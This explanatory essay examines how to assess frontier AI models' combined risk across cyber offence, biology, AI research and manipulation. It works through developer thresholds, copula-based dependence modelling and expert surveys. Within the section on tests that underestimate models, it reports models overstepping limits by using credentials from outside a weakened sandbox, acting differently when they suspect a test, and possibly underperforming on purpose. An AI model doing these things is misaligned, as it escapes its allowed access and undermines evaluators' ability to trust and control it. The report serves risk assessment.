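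Risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology, so the four records may well come from different developers' models. They don't show that one model became more dangerous in all four domains. A percentage rise also doesn't show whether the index has passed a level that anyone would call severe.

The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four of Concordia AI's domains. Yet OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025. These results are compatible because Concordia AI gives credit for safe behaviour, while OpenAI's level describes the capability that makes safeguards necessary. If someone stole the weights and removed the refusals, OpenAI's level would better describe the risk.

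Concordia AI's refusal figures do show an overlap between biology and chemistry. On SOSBench, a set of harmful scientific questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the biology questions, and only 30% refused more than 80% of the chemistry questions. So 85% missed that threshold in biology and 70% missed it in chemistry. If the same models took both tests, at least 55% missed it in both.

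That overlap depends on the choice of test. On SciKnowEval, another biology benchmark, 40% of models passed the same mark. With 60% failing in biology and 70% in chemistry, the share that must have failed both drops to at least 30%. Weak refusals are also dangerous only if the model is capable of giving harmful help. A small model that answers every question badly would count towards the 55% without posing a severe risk in either domain.

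UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with human experts instead of giving them an index score. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and focuses on models released up to October 2025.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% completed (early 2024) | 50% completed |
| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
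| Open-ended biology questions | Below experts with PhDs (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% completed (2023) | 60% completed |

The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher would be about 61%, with many answers still wrong. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to build a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to design one from start to finish. In 2025, AISI for the first time saw a model complete a cyber offence task that would normally require more than ten years of experience.

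AISI's charts track the best score so far in each domain, so they do not show whether the same model led in both cyber offence and biology. AISI says it does not intend to compare particular models or developers, which is a reasonable policy for a body that depends on developers' cooperation. It presumably has results for individual models that would show this, at least for those it tested in both domains.

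Some of AISI's most realistic tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent has to carry out an attack by itself. The 32-step attack is one such test. AISI also ran range tests on Claude Opus 5 for Anthropic in July 2026. Range tests show whether a model can combine separate skills into a complete attack, so they make the cyber entry much more informative but add nothing to the other columns.

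Results after safeguards may also vary between domains within one model. For certain kinds of harmful request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a filter that works well for biology also works well for cyber.

### An exposure table for five current models

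The developers' own classifications come closer to covering every domain for a single system. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind sets levels for CBRN threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also tracks stealth and situational awareness, which could help a model avoid oversight.

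In the table, "treated as crossed" means that the developer applies the rules for a level but may not have proved that the model reached it. "No threshold" means that the developer's main framework does not set one. "Open" means that the developer tracks the domain but the table lists no level for the model. An open entry is not evidence that the model is safe.

| Model | Cyber offence | Biology and chemistry | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
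|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Crossed (Critical) | Open | Open | No threshold |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Crossed (Critical) | Open | Open | No threshold |
| Claude Opus 5 | No threshold | Treated as crossed (CB-1), not crossed (CB-2) | Not crossed | No threshold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No threshold | Treated as crossed (CB-1), not crossed (CB-2) | Not crossed | No threshold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Open | Open | Open | Open |

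Anthropic uses CB-1 for the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for the ability to help make novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts.

Astra's cyber entry was undetermined for several weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that it had gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. An assessor who counted "cannot rule out" as zero in August would have been wrong within a month.

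The entries marked "crossed" and "treated as crossed" describe models' capabilities before safeguards, so evidence about safeguards doesn't change them. OpenAI (2026) calls Astra the most capable model it has broadly deployed, so the company evidently considers the risk that remains with safeguards acceptable. Its evidence on safeguards includes the finding that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to requests for help with violent attacks or fraud. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards.

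GPT-6 Cyber has the same cyber level as Astra, but OpenAI gives it only to vetted security customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. If a criminal passed the vetting, the Critical rating would describe the danger fairly well, whereas a criminal using Astra would still have to defeat its safeguards.

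Google made a similar distinction for Argon. A Google executive says in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* that trusted defenders and the company's own teams will receive the model without cyber guardrails. An assessment of exposure after safeguards would therefore need at least two rows for Argon, one with cyber guardrails and one without.

Anthropic's newest models make a row even harder to define. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber tasks such as writing exploits. When Fable blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead. Since Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1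 capabilities, the biology risk from Fable also depends on Opus 5's safeguards.

The results for Opus 5.5 and Astra do not automatically apply to Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Each new version needs its own row, even if it has many of its predecessor's abilities.

### Counting under each company's thresholds

Anthropic treats Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as having crossed CB-1 but not the threshold for AI research, so each has a count of one and neither is jointly exposed under Anthropic's definitions. At the stricter level, where only CB-2 counts for biology, both have a count of zero.

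Astra's count at the High level is at least one. It would be two if Astra also qualifies in biology, and three if it qualifies in self-improvement as well. OpenAI treated a much older model as High in biology 14 months before releasing Astra, so two seems more likely than one. This is an inference, so the table should keep the range of one to three. The same range applies to GPT-6 Cyber.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reports that the safety assessment for Argon cannot rule out various thresholds, so at least some of the open entries should read "undetermined". This does not establish how many domains are affected, because two of those thresholds might belong to the same domain. According to the contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company assesses CBRN threats at both its main level and its lower "tracked" level.

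| Model | Columns with a threshold | Count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 0 to 4 |

So at most three of the five models, and possibly none, have joint exposure under their developers' own rules. The two Claude models do not.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a Claude model cannot score in the cyber column however capable it becomes, and the scores therefore don't show that Opus 5.5 is safer than Astra. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equalled or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its system card. Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 and its safeguarded counterpart, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to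 Help Net Security.

OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Opus 5.5 would plausibly qualify, although rediscovering vulnerabilities isn't the same as exploiting new ones. Its count would then rise from one to two without any change in the model. Under Anthropic's rules, Astra's Critical result would not count, leaving it with a total between zero and two. The order of the two models could therefore reverse depending on whose rules an assessor used.

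Applying one company's rules to every model would solve only part of the problem, because the companies also use different tests, give models different tools and compare them with different baselines. An assessor would need to run the same tests on all the models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence. Most of the 24 countries in the study had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

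### Domains that nobody tested

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven independent experts grade nine companies, criticises xAI for having no data on automated AI research. If an assessor entered missing data as zero, a company could lower its models' counts by testing less. The entry should read "not assessed", and each such entry widens the range of possible counts by one.

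In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic uses a capability threshold for weapons but not for loss of control. Instead, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. This rating takes account of how the model behaves and how the company monitors it, so it already includes some safeguards and doesn't belong beside CB-1 in a count of capabilities.

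Anthropic attributes its higher estimate of misalignment risk partly to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so a single incident can affect both the cyber and misalignment assessments. An assessor who counted both would need to check whether the evidence shows two separate dangers or the same behaviour described twice.

### Tests that underestimate a model

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it suitable tools and enough attempts. Scaffolds are software built around a model to help it use tools and complete long tasks. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do.

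The "crossed" entries in the table are more reliable than the "not crossed" ones, because weak elicitation can easily make a dangerous model look safe but can hardly make a harmless model complete a difficult attack. Astra's cyber result is therefore fairly safe from this kind of error, whereas Opus 5.5's results for CB-2 and AI research could be too low.

If Opus 5.5 had actually reached CB-2, its ordinary count would still be one, because biology and chemistry already count through CB-1. If it had actually crossed the AI research threshold, its count would rise to two. So whether Opus 5.5 is jointly exposed under Anthropic's rules depends entirely on the AI research entry.

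That entry relies heavily on judgement. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its research staff, that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the autonomy tests are fully saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. The company therefore has no clear test result for the decision that most affects the count.

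The entries for successive models are also less independent than they look. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed every threshold that earlier models had passed. For thresholds that Mythos had not passed, the company judged Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos and concluded that it had not passed them either. The comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 takes the same approach. This saves much testing and is sensible when two models are similar. But if the original judgement was wrong, several rows will contain the same error, and an assessor might mistake their agreement for extra evidence.

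Models may also notice that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The problem affects tests of behaviour most directly. More than 1,800 scenarios used a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that had been deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. This might be a real improvement, but some of the difference could be because Mythos 5.2 recognised the test and behaved more carefully.

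A model might deliberately do badly on capability tests. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of models trying it on their own. The suspicion recorded in newer models makes that finding less reassuring. Google's CBRN tests of Argon include a separate assessment of deliberate underperformance, which is a good precedent for the other domains.

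### Companies that grade themselves

A developer usually chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. It may understate risks that would delay a release, but in cyber offence it could also have an incentive to overstate them. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber to security professionals, who want a model that can find and exploit flaws, so a Critical rating is partly an advertisement. A high rating for biological weapons has much less commercial appeal. Self-reporting might therefore distort the comparison between two domains, even within a single row.

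Selective comparisons are another problem. According to thezvi, Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing whichever makes Argon look better. The scores may all be correct, but the changing comparison would mislead readers about progress.

Outside testing reduces these problems. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, AISI, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the underlying model. Google's report on Argon also includes external safety testing. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

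Even a perfect audit of the test results would not change some of the counts. For example, an auditor could confirm everything Anthropic reports about Opus 5.5's cyber abilities, and the model's count would still be one, because Anthropic decides which domains have a threshold. To establish whether Opus 5.5 is jointly exposed in a sense that also applies to Astra, the auditor would need authority to set the thresholds as well as check the results.

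## Estimating the probability that severe harms occur together

Joint exposure means only that a system has crossed thresholds in several domains, so even a well-audited finding does not establish how likely the harms are. Suppose an assessor estimates that, over the next five years, a system has a 10% chance of contributing to a severe cyberattack and a 10% chance of contributing to a severe biological attack. Each figure is a marginal probability, which is the probability of severe harm in one domain regardless of what happens in the others. These two figures alone do not determine the probability that the system contributes to both attacks.

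### The range that two probabilities allow

The two attacks might never happen together, or they might always happen together. The assessor's estimates fit both cases and everything in between.

| Relationship between the attacks | Both | Cyber only | Biology only | Neither | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Independent | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% | 19% |
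| Always together | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |

For any two harms A and B, the probability of both is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). The probability of at least one follows from it:

P(at least one) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

The same limits applied to the overlap between the ten hypothetical models at the start, with counts in place of probabilities.

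Two attacks are independent if learning whether one happened would not change the estimate for the other. Analysts like to assume independence because it lets them multiply probabilities. If each attack has a 10% chance, independence implies a 1% chance of both (10% × 10%) and a 19% chance of at least one. Without that assumption, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. Assuming independence therefore puts the first estimate near the bottom of its range and the second near the top.

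The true chance of both attacks could be below 1%. The developer might withdraw the system after the first attack, making the second less likely, or a group might have money for only one attack. An assessor who thinks such effects are unimportant can narrow the range to 1% to 10% for both attacks, and 10% to 19% for at least one.

If each attack would kill 10,000 people, the expected total is 2,000 deaths in every row of the table, but the severity of the worst outcomes differs. Over the worst 5% of outcomes, the average is 10,000 deaths if the attacks never happen together, 12,000 if they are independent and 20,000 if they always happen together.

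### When one failure leads to both harms

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one fault disables several parts at once. For example, two backup pumps will both stop if they share a power supply and it fails. For an AI system, the shared part might be the refusal mechanism or the security around the model's weights.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the system's shared safeguards fail during the five years. If they fail, each attack has a 40% chance of happening. If they hold, each has a 2.5% chance. Within each of these two cases, the attacks are independent. Then:

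P(each attack) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10

P(both attacks) = 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0325

The marginal probabilities are still 10%, but the chance of both is 3.25%, more than three times the 1% expected under independence. The chance of at least one falls from 19% to 16.75%. If one attack happens, the chance of the other rises from 10% to 32.5%, because there is now an 80% chance that the safeguards have failed.

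The error from multiplying grows with the number of domains. The table extends the example to more harms with the same probabilities.

| Number of harms | All of them, if independent | All of them, with the common cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.28% | 13 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 |

Knowing that a common cause exists is not enough to calculate the joint probability. Suppose instead that the shared safeguards have only a 5% chance of failing, but both attacks are certain if they fail. If each attack has about a 5.3% chance when the safeguards hold, the marginals are again 10%, and the chance of both attacks is about 5.3%. An assessor looking only at the marginals could not distinguish this system from the previous one.

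The model also helps in deciding what to fix. In the first version, halving the chance that the shared safeguards fail would cut each attack's probability from 10% to 6.25% and the chance of both attacks to about 1.7%. A dedicated biology filter that halved the biological risk, whether or not the shared safeguards failed, would cut the chance of both attacks by a similar amount, to 1.6%, but would leave the cyber risk at 10%.

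All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Red-teamers, who probe a system for weaknesses, can estimate how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, but they can't easily estimate how often someone who defeats them will go on to carry out an attack. The model at least separates these two questions, so that evidence about one isn't mistaken for evidence about the other.

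### Copulas and tail dependence

So far this section has treated each harm as either happening or not. Losses also vary in size, and an assessor may want to know whether an exceptionally bad year for cyberattacks tends to be exceptionally bad for another kind of harm too. Banks and insurers use copulas to model this kind of dependence. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying them to AI.

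A copula describes how two quantities move together, separately from how large each one usually is. The analyst first replaces every loss with its percentile, so that a loss larger than 90% of losses in its own domain becomes 0.9. This puts a dollar figure and a number of deaths on the same scale. The copula *C*(*u*, *v*) is the probability that the first loss is at or below percentile *u* and the second at or below percentile *v*. Sklar's theorem, the mathematical basis of the method, guarantees that any joint distribution *F* can be written in terms of its marginal distributions *F*₁ and *F*₂ and a copula:

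*F*(*x*, *y*) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*), *F*₂(*y*))

An analyst can therefore estimate the losses in each domain first and then choose the copula. For independent losses, *C*(*u*, *v*) is *u* × *v*. The probability that both losses exceed percentile *u* is 1 − 2*u* + *C*(*u*, *u*). At the 90th percentile, this probability for independent losses is 1 − 1.8 + 0.81, or 1%, which matches the earlier table.

Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme values in two domains to occur together. To measure it, the analyst asks how likely the second loss is to exceed a high percentile, given that the first one does, and then moves that percentile towards the maximum:

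λ = limit, as *u* approaches 1, of [1 − 2*u* + *C*(*u*, *u*)] ÷ (1 − *u*)

If λ is zero, the chance that an extreme loss in one domain comes with an equally extreme loss in the other falls toward zero as the losses get more extreme. If λ is 0.6, that chance is about 60% even for the very worst losses.

Among the families of copulas that Perrier lists are the Gaussian, Clayton and Gumbel. The Gaussian copula has the dependence of the bell-shaped normal distribution, and its λ is zero unless the correlation is perfect. The other two have short formulas, in which a larger θ means stronger dependence:

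Clayton: *C*(*u*, *v*) = (*u*^(−θ) + *v*^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with λ = 0

Gumbel: *C*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−[(−ln *u*)^θ + (−ln *v*)^θ]^(1/θ)), with λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ)

The three copulas in the next table have the same overall correlation, a Kendall's tau of 0.5. This means that for two randomly chosen years, there is a 75% chance that the year with the larger loss in the first domain also has the larger loss in the second. The entries show the chance that the second loss is as extreme as the first.

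| Copula | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Clayton | 25% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Gaussian | 47% | 27% | 17% |
| Gumbel | 62% | 59% | 59% |

Losses in the worst 1% are about 20 times as likely to occur together under the Gumbel copula as under the Clayton copula. A single correlation figure, even an accurate one, isn't enough to determine which copula is right.

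Much longer records than anyone has could not distinguish the Gumbel, Gaussian and Clayton copulas either. In a century of annual losses in two domains, analysts would expect about 0.6 years in which both losses were among the worst 1% under the Gumbel copula, 0.3 under the Gaussian and 0.03 under the Clayton. Even under the Gumbel copula, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no such year. A century without one would therefore be consistent with all three copulas, and general-purpose AI systems have been widely available for only a few years.

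When AI data are missing, Perrier proposes borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. For a warehouse where AI controls the robots that pick goods, an analyst could start with the failure records of older robots and add a small chance of an extreme failure. The analyst could also start with the old system's distribution and re-estimate it as data from the AI system arrive. Both approaches supply a distribution of losses for one component. They help less with estimating the dependence between two harms, because the analyst would need a lookalike for the pair, and no older technology has clearly contributed to both cybercrime and sophisticated biological attacks.

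Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect the dependence between events. The paper recommends reporting uncertainty explicitly and updating risk models as evaluations and incidents supply new evidence. Showing a joint estimate under several copulas would be more honest than picking one and reporting a precise number.

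### General capability as a common cause

A system's general capability is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Better reasoning, longer memory and more reliable use of tools could help with both hacking and biology. Statisticians represent this idea with a general factor, a single number *g* for each model that partly determines its score on every benchmark:

score on benchmark *j* = *a*ⱼ × *g* + a part specific to that benchmark

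If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their *a* values. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the correlation would be 0.72.

Recent test results give this idea some support, since the UK AI Security Institute reported gains in cyber offence, biology and software engineering over roughly the same years. But two things that rise over time will appear correlated even if neither affects the other, so a better test would compare models released at about the same time. The factor looks less general in such comparisons, since even the two persuasion tests by Liu and colleagues ranked the same ten models differently.

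Anthropic nevertheless relied on something like a general factor when it inferred some of Claude Opus 5's threshold results from those of an earlier model. If models' biology skills can improve separately from their coding skills, Anthropic could miss a dangerous model by inferring results this way.

Even a strong correlation between capabilities would not establish a correlation between harms. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks, and point out that analyses based on capability often leave out the attackers' behaviour, the target and the path to harm. These can differ completely between domains. A criminal gang may use a model's coding ability within a day of release, while the model's knowledge of biology remains unused because nobody with a laboratory wants to build a weapon. Better coding also helps defenders repair their software, which might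 reduce cyber harm while biological risk rises.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of two harms can also understate the chance that both occur when the assessor doesn't know what the model can do. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of having crossed the thresholds for both cyber offence and biology, and otherwise has crossed neither. If it has crossed them, each severe harm has a 20% chance of happening, independently of the other. If it hasn't, neither harm can happen. Before testing, each harm has a probability of 10%, and both together have a probability of 0.5 × 0.2², or 2%, which is twice the 1% given by multiplying the separate probabilities.

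Now suppose the tests show that the model has crossed both thresholds. Each harm has a probability of 20%, and both together have a probability of 4%, which is exactly 20% × 20%. Confirming the model's capability has doubled the probability of each harm, but the two harms are no longer correlated, because capability linked them only while the assessor was unsure about it. Any remaining dependence must come from something still uncertain, such as whether the safeguards will hold.

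A correlation across many models is thus a poor substitute for the dependence between harms from one well-tested model. It is more useful for making forecasts about a model that doesn't exist yet or filling in an entry a developer left blank.

### Four kinds of social harm in the same answers

Few studies have directly measured how harms occur together. One of them, *SHARP* (Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles; Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), tested eleven language models on the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored each answer for bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and epistemic unreliability, which covers unsound or misleading claims. The judges were not told which model had written each answer. Their combined scores for each dimension range from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse.

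SHARP combines the four scores with the formula that engineers use for the chance that at least one of several independent parts fails:

*H* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)(1 − *h*₄)

An answer that scored 0.1 on every dimension would have an *H* of about 0.34. If those scores were probabilities, the chance of at least one harm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, and it would be 0.34 only if the harms were independent. Abhishek and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities and that they use *H* to compare answers, not to predict how often harm occurs.

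Because *H* bunches up close to 1 for the worst answers, they convert it to a scale with no upper limit:

*L* = −ln(1 − *H*)

*L* is the sum of −ln(1 − *h*) over the four dimensions, with a tiny correction to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when *h* = 1. For each model, they then average *L* over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901. Banks call this kind of average "expected shortfall" or "conditional value at risk", and the calculation above of deaths in the worst 5% of outcomes also used it.

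The results range from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Abhishek and colleagues argue that ordinary averages hide such extremes, and they report more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar average risk. In their published scores, however, models whose averages are within 10% of each other have worst-5% scores that differ by at most about 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) and a slightly higher worst-5% score (3.78 against 3.50), but the confidence intervals for the worst-5% scores overlap considerably. The tail is still worth examining because the average is a poor guide to how bad the worst answers are, but ranking the models in this sample by the tail instead of the average changes their order very little.

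The published averages rank the 11 models in almost the same order from safest to riskiest on all four dimensions, so some shared factor affects all four. Greater capability is unlikely to be the factor that increases harm, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models in the sample, has the lowest average on every dimension, and the much older Llama 3.1 405B has the highest. Better safety training could explain the pattern. So could the judges, if they tend to score an answer harshly on every dimension once they find fault with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the judges, but removing the scores it gave changed the ranking by worst-5% score only slightly.

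### Why the correlation falls among the worst answers

Abhishek and colleagues also tested whether the four dimensions are independent. For each model, they calculated the correlation between every pair of dimensions and averaged the six results. Over all prompts, the average correlation ranges from 0.638 to 0.894, so the dimensions are far from independent. Among the worst 5% of prompts by *L*, it falls to between 0.012 and 0.483. They conclude that the worst harm often comes from a failure in one dimension, and that the independence formula is a reasonable approximation for the worst prompts.

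That conclusion would be reassuring if it held for severe harms, because disasters in different domains would then tend to happen separately. But the way the authors selected the prompts could by itself produce much of the fall.

An example with two dice shows why. Across all 36 possible rolls, the dice are independent, so their correlation is zero. Among the six rolls that total at least ten (4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4, 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6), the correlation is −0.5, because a low number on one die stays in the group only if the other die is high enough to make up for it. Choosing the prompts with the highest *L* has the same effect, since *L* is a sum over the four dimensions.

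If four scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.80 between each pair, keeping only the 5% of cases with the highest total lowers the correlation to about 0.25, even though the scores are related in the same way at the extreme as elsewhere. The correlation averaged over SHARP's 11 models falls from 0.82 to 0.24, and selection alone would reduce it to about 0.28.

So selection could account for nearly all of the average fall, but it does not reproduce the pattern from model to model.

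| Model | All prompts | Worst 5%, as measured | Worst 5%, expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.638 | 0.483 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.743 | 0.448 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.819 | 0.283 | 0.29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | 0.012 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.894 | 0.135 | 0.49 |

Among the worst answers, scores on different dimensions are more correlated than selection would predict for the two Claude models, and less correlated for gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large. The prediction is only a rough guide because it assumes a normal distribution, whereas SHARP's scores cannot exceed 1 and most are low. The correlations are also imprecise, since each is based on about 45 prompts. The logarithm in *L* probably affects them too. An answer that scores 0.98 on one dimension and zero on the other three has an *L* of 3.9, while an answer that scores 0.6 on all four has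 an *L* of 3.7. Answers with one nearly maximal score therefore tend to rank among the worst, and models that produce many such answers would show lower correlations in the tail.

Several kinds of harm can be present together even when the correlation between them in the selected group is low. In the normal example, each of the four scores averages 1.9 standard deviations above its usual level in the top 5% of cases. The low correlation means only that, among these very bad cases, the worst on one dimension are not reliably the worst on another.

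SHARP's own results suggest the same. SHARP calculates the overall magnitude of harm in each answer as the square root of the average squared score. An answer with one dimension at its maximum and the others at zero would have a magnitude of 0.5, and one with two dimensions at the maximum would have 0.707. For gpt-oss-120b, which has the lowest correlation in the tail, the worst 5% of answers by magnitude average 0.715, so at least some of them must be harmful on three or more dimensions.

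A fairer test would select prompts by one dimension at a time. An analyst could take the 45 prompts with the worst scores for bias and count how many are also among the 45 worst for epistemic unreliability. If the two dimensions were independent, about two prompts would appear in both groups. A count of 20 would mean strong dependence in the tail, whatever the correlation within the selected group. This test applies the tail-dependence measure defined above to a real sample. An analyst could also simulate scores with a known copula, apply SHARP's selection rule, and check whether the real correlations are still unusually low compared with the simulated ones.

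SHARP does not measure catastrophic harm. Its prompts are single questions, mainly in English and from a Western perspective, and its worst outcome is an extremely biased or misleading answer. It included no attempts to attack a network or make a pathogen. A model can also lower its score by refusing to answer. We cannot use the dependence between bias and unfairness in a paragraph of text to estimate the dependence between a cyberattack and an epidemic. The warning about selection still applies, because anyone who studies only the worst incidents in a database could make the same mistake.

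### Eighteen domains at ten per cent

For catastrophic harm, the available figures come from expert judgement. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their anonymous estimates after seeing one another's. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 24 domains of AI risk. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

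The highest level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. If organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe is at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. These are the figures for the five domains with the highest average severity.

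| Domain | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe gives the chance of avoiding all of them only if the catastrophes are independent. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, so the chance of at least one would be about 85%. Some readers will assume independence, do this calculation, and conclude that the experts think catastrophe is almost certain.

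The estimates do not support that conclusion. The headline figure guarantees only a 10% chance of at least one of the 18 catastrophes, which would be the chance if they always happened together. The table raises this minimum to 21.5%, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. The 18 estimates add up to more than 100%, so it could also be certain that at least one happens. For the five domains in the table alone, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%, and it would be 63% if the catastrophes were independent.

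Saeri and colleagues warn against this misreading in a footnote, which says that the joint probability "was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated". MIT's summary of the study for a wider audience, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the headline about 18 domains without that warning.

Severe harms in different domains are likely to be correlated. Some domains overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help with making a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", in which case one attack would count as two catastrophes. Other domains are closer to causes than to harms. In competitive dynamics, for example, developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems, which would make several of the other catastrophes more likely. Saeri and colleagues also note that a single model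 can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so those risks depend partly on the same safeguards.

Averaging experts' answers can also hide dependence. Suppose half of a panel thinks catastrophe is impossible in each of two domains, and the other half gives each a 20% chance and considers them independent. The panel's average is 10% for each domain, and multiplying those averages gives a 1% chance of both. But the experts' own estimates of the chance of both are zero and 4%, which average to 2%. The combined estimates therefore imply that the harms are dependent, even though every expert believes they are independent. In the real study, this would be hard to check by comparing the averages, because experts rated only the domains they knew about, and the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

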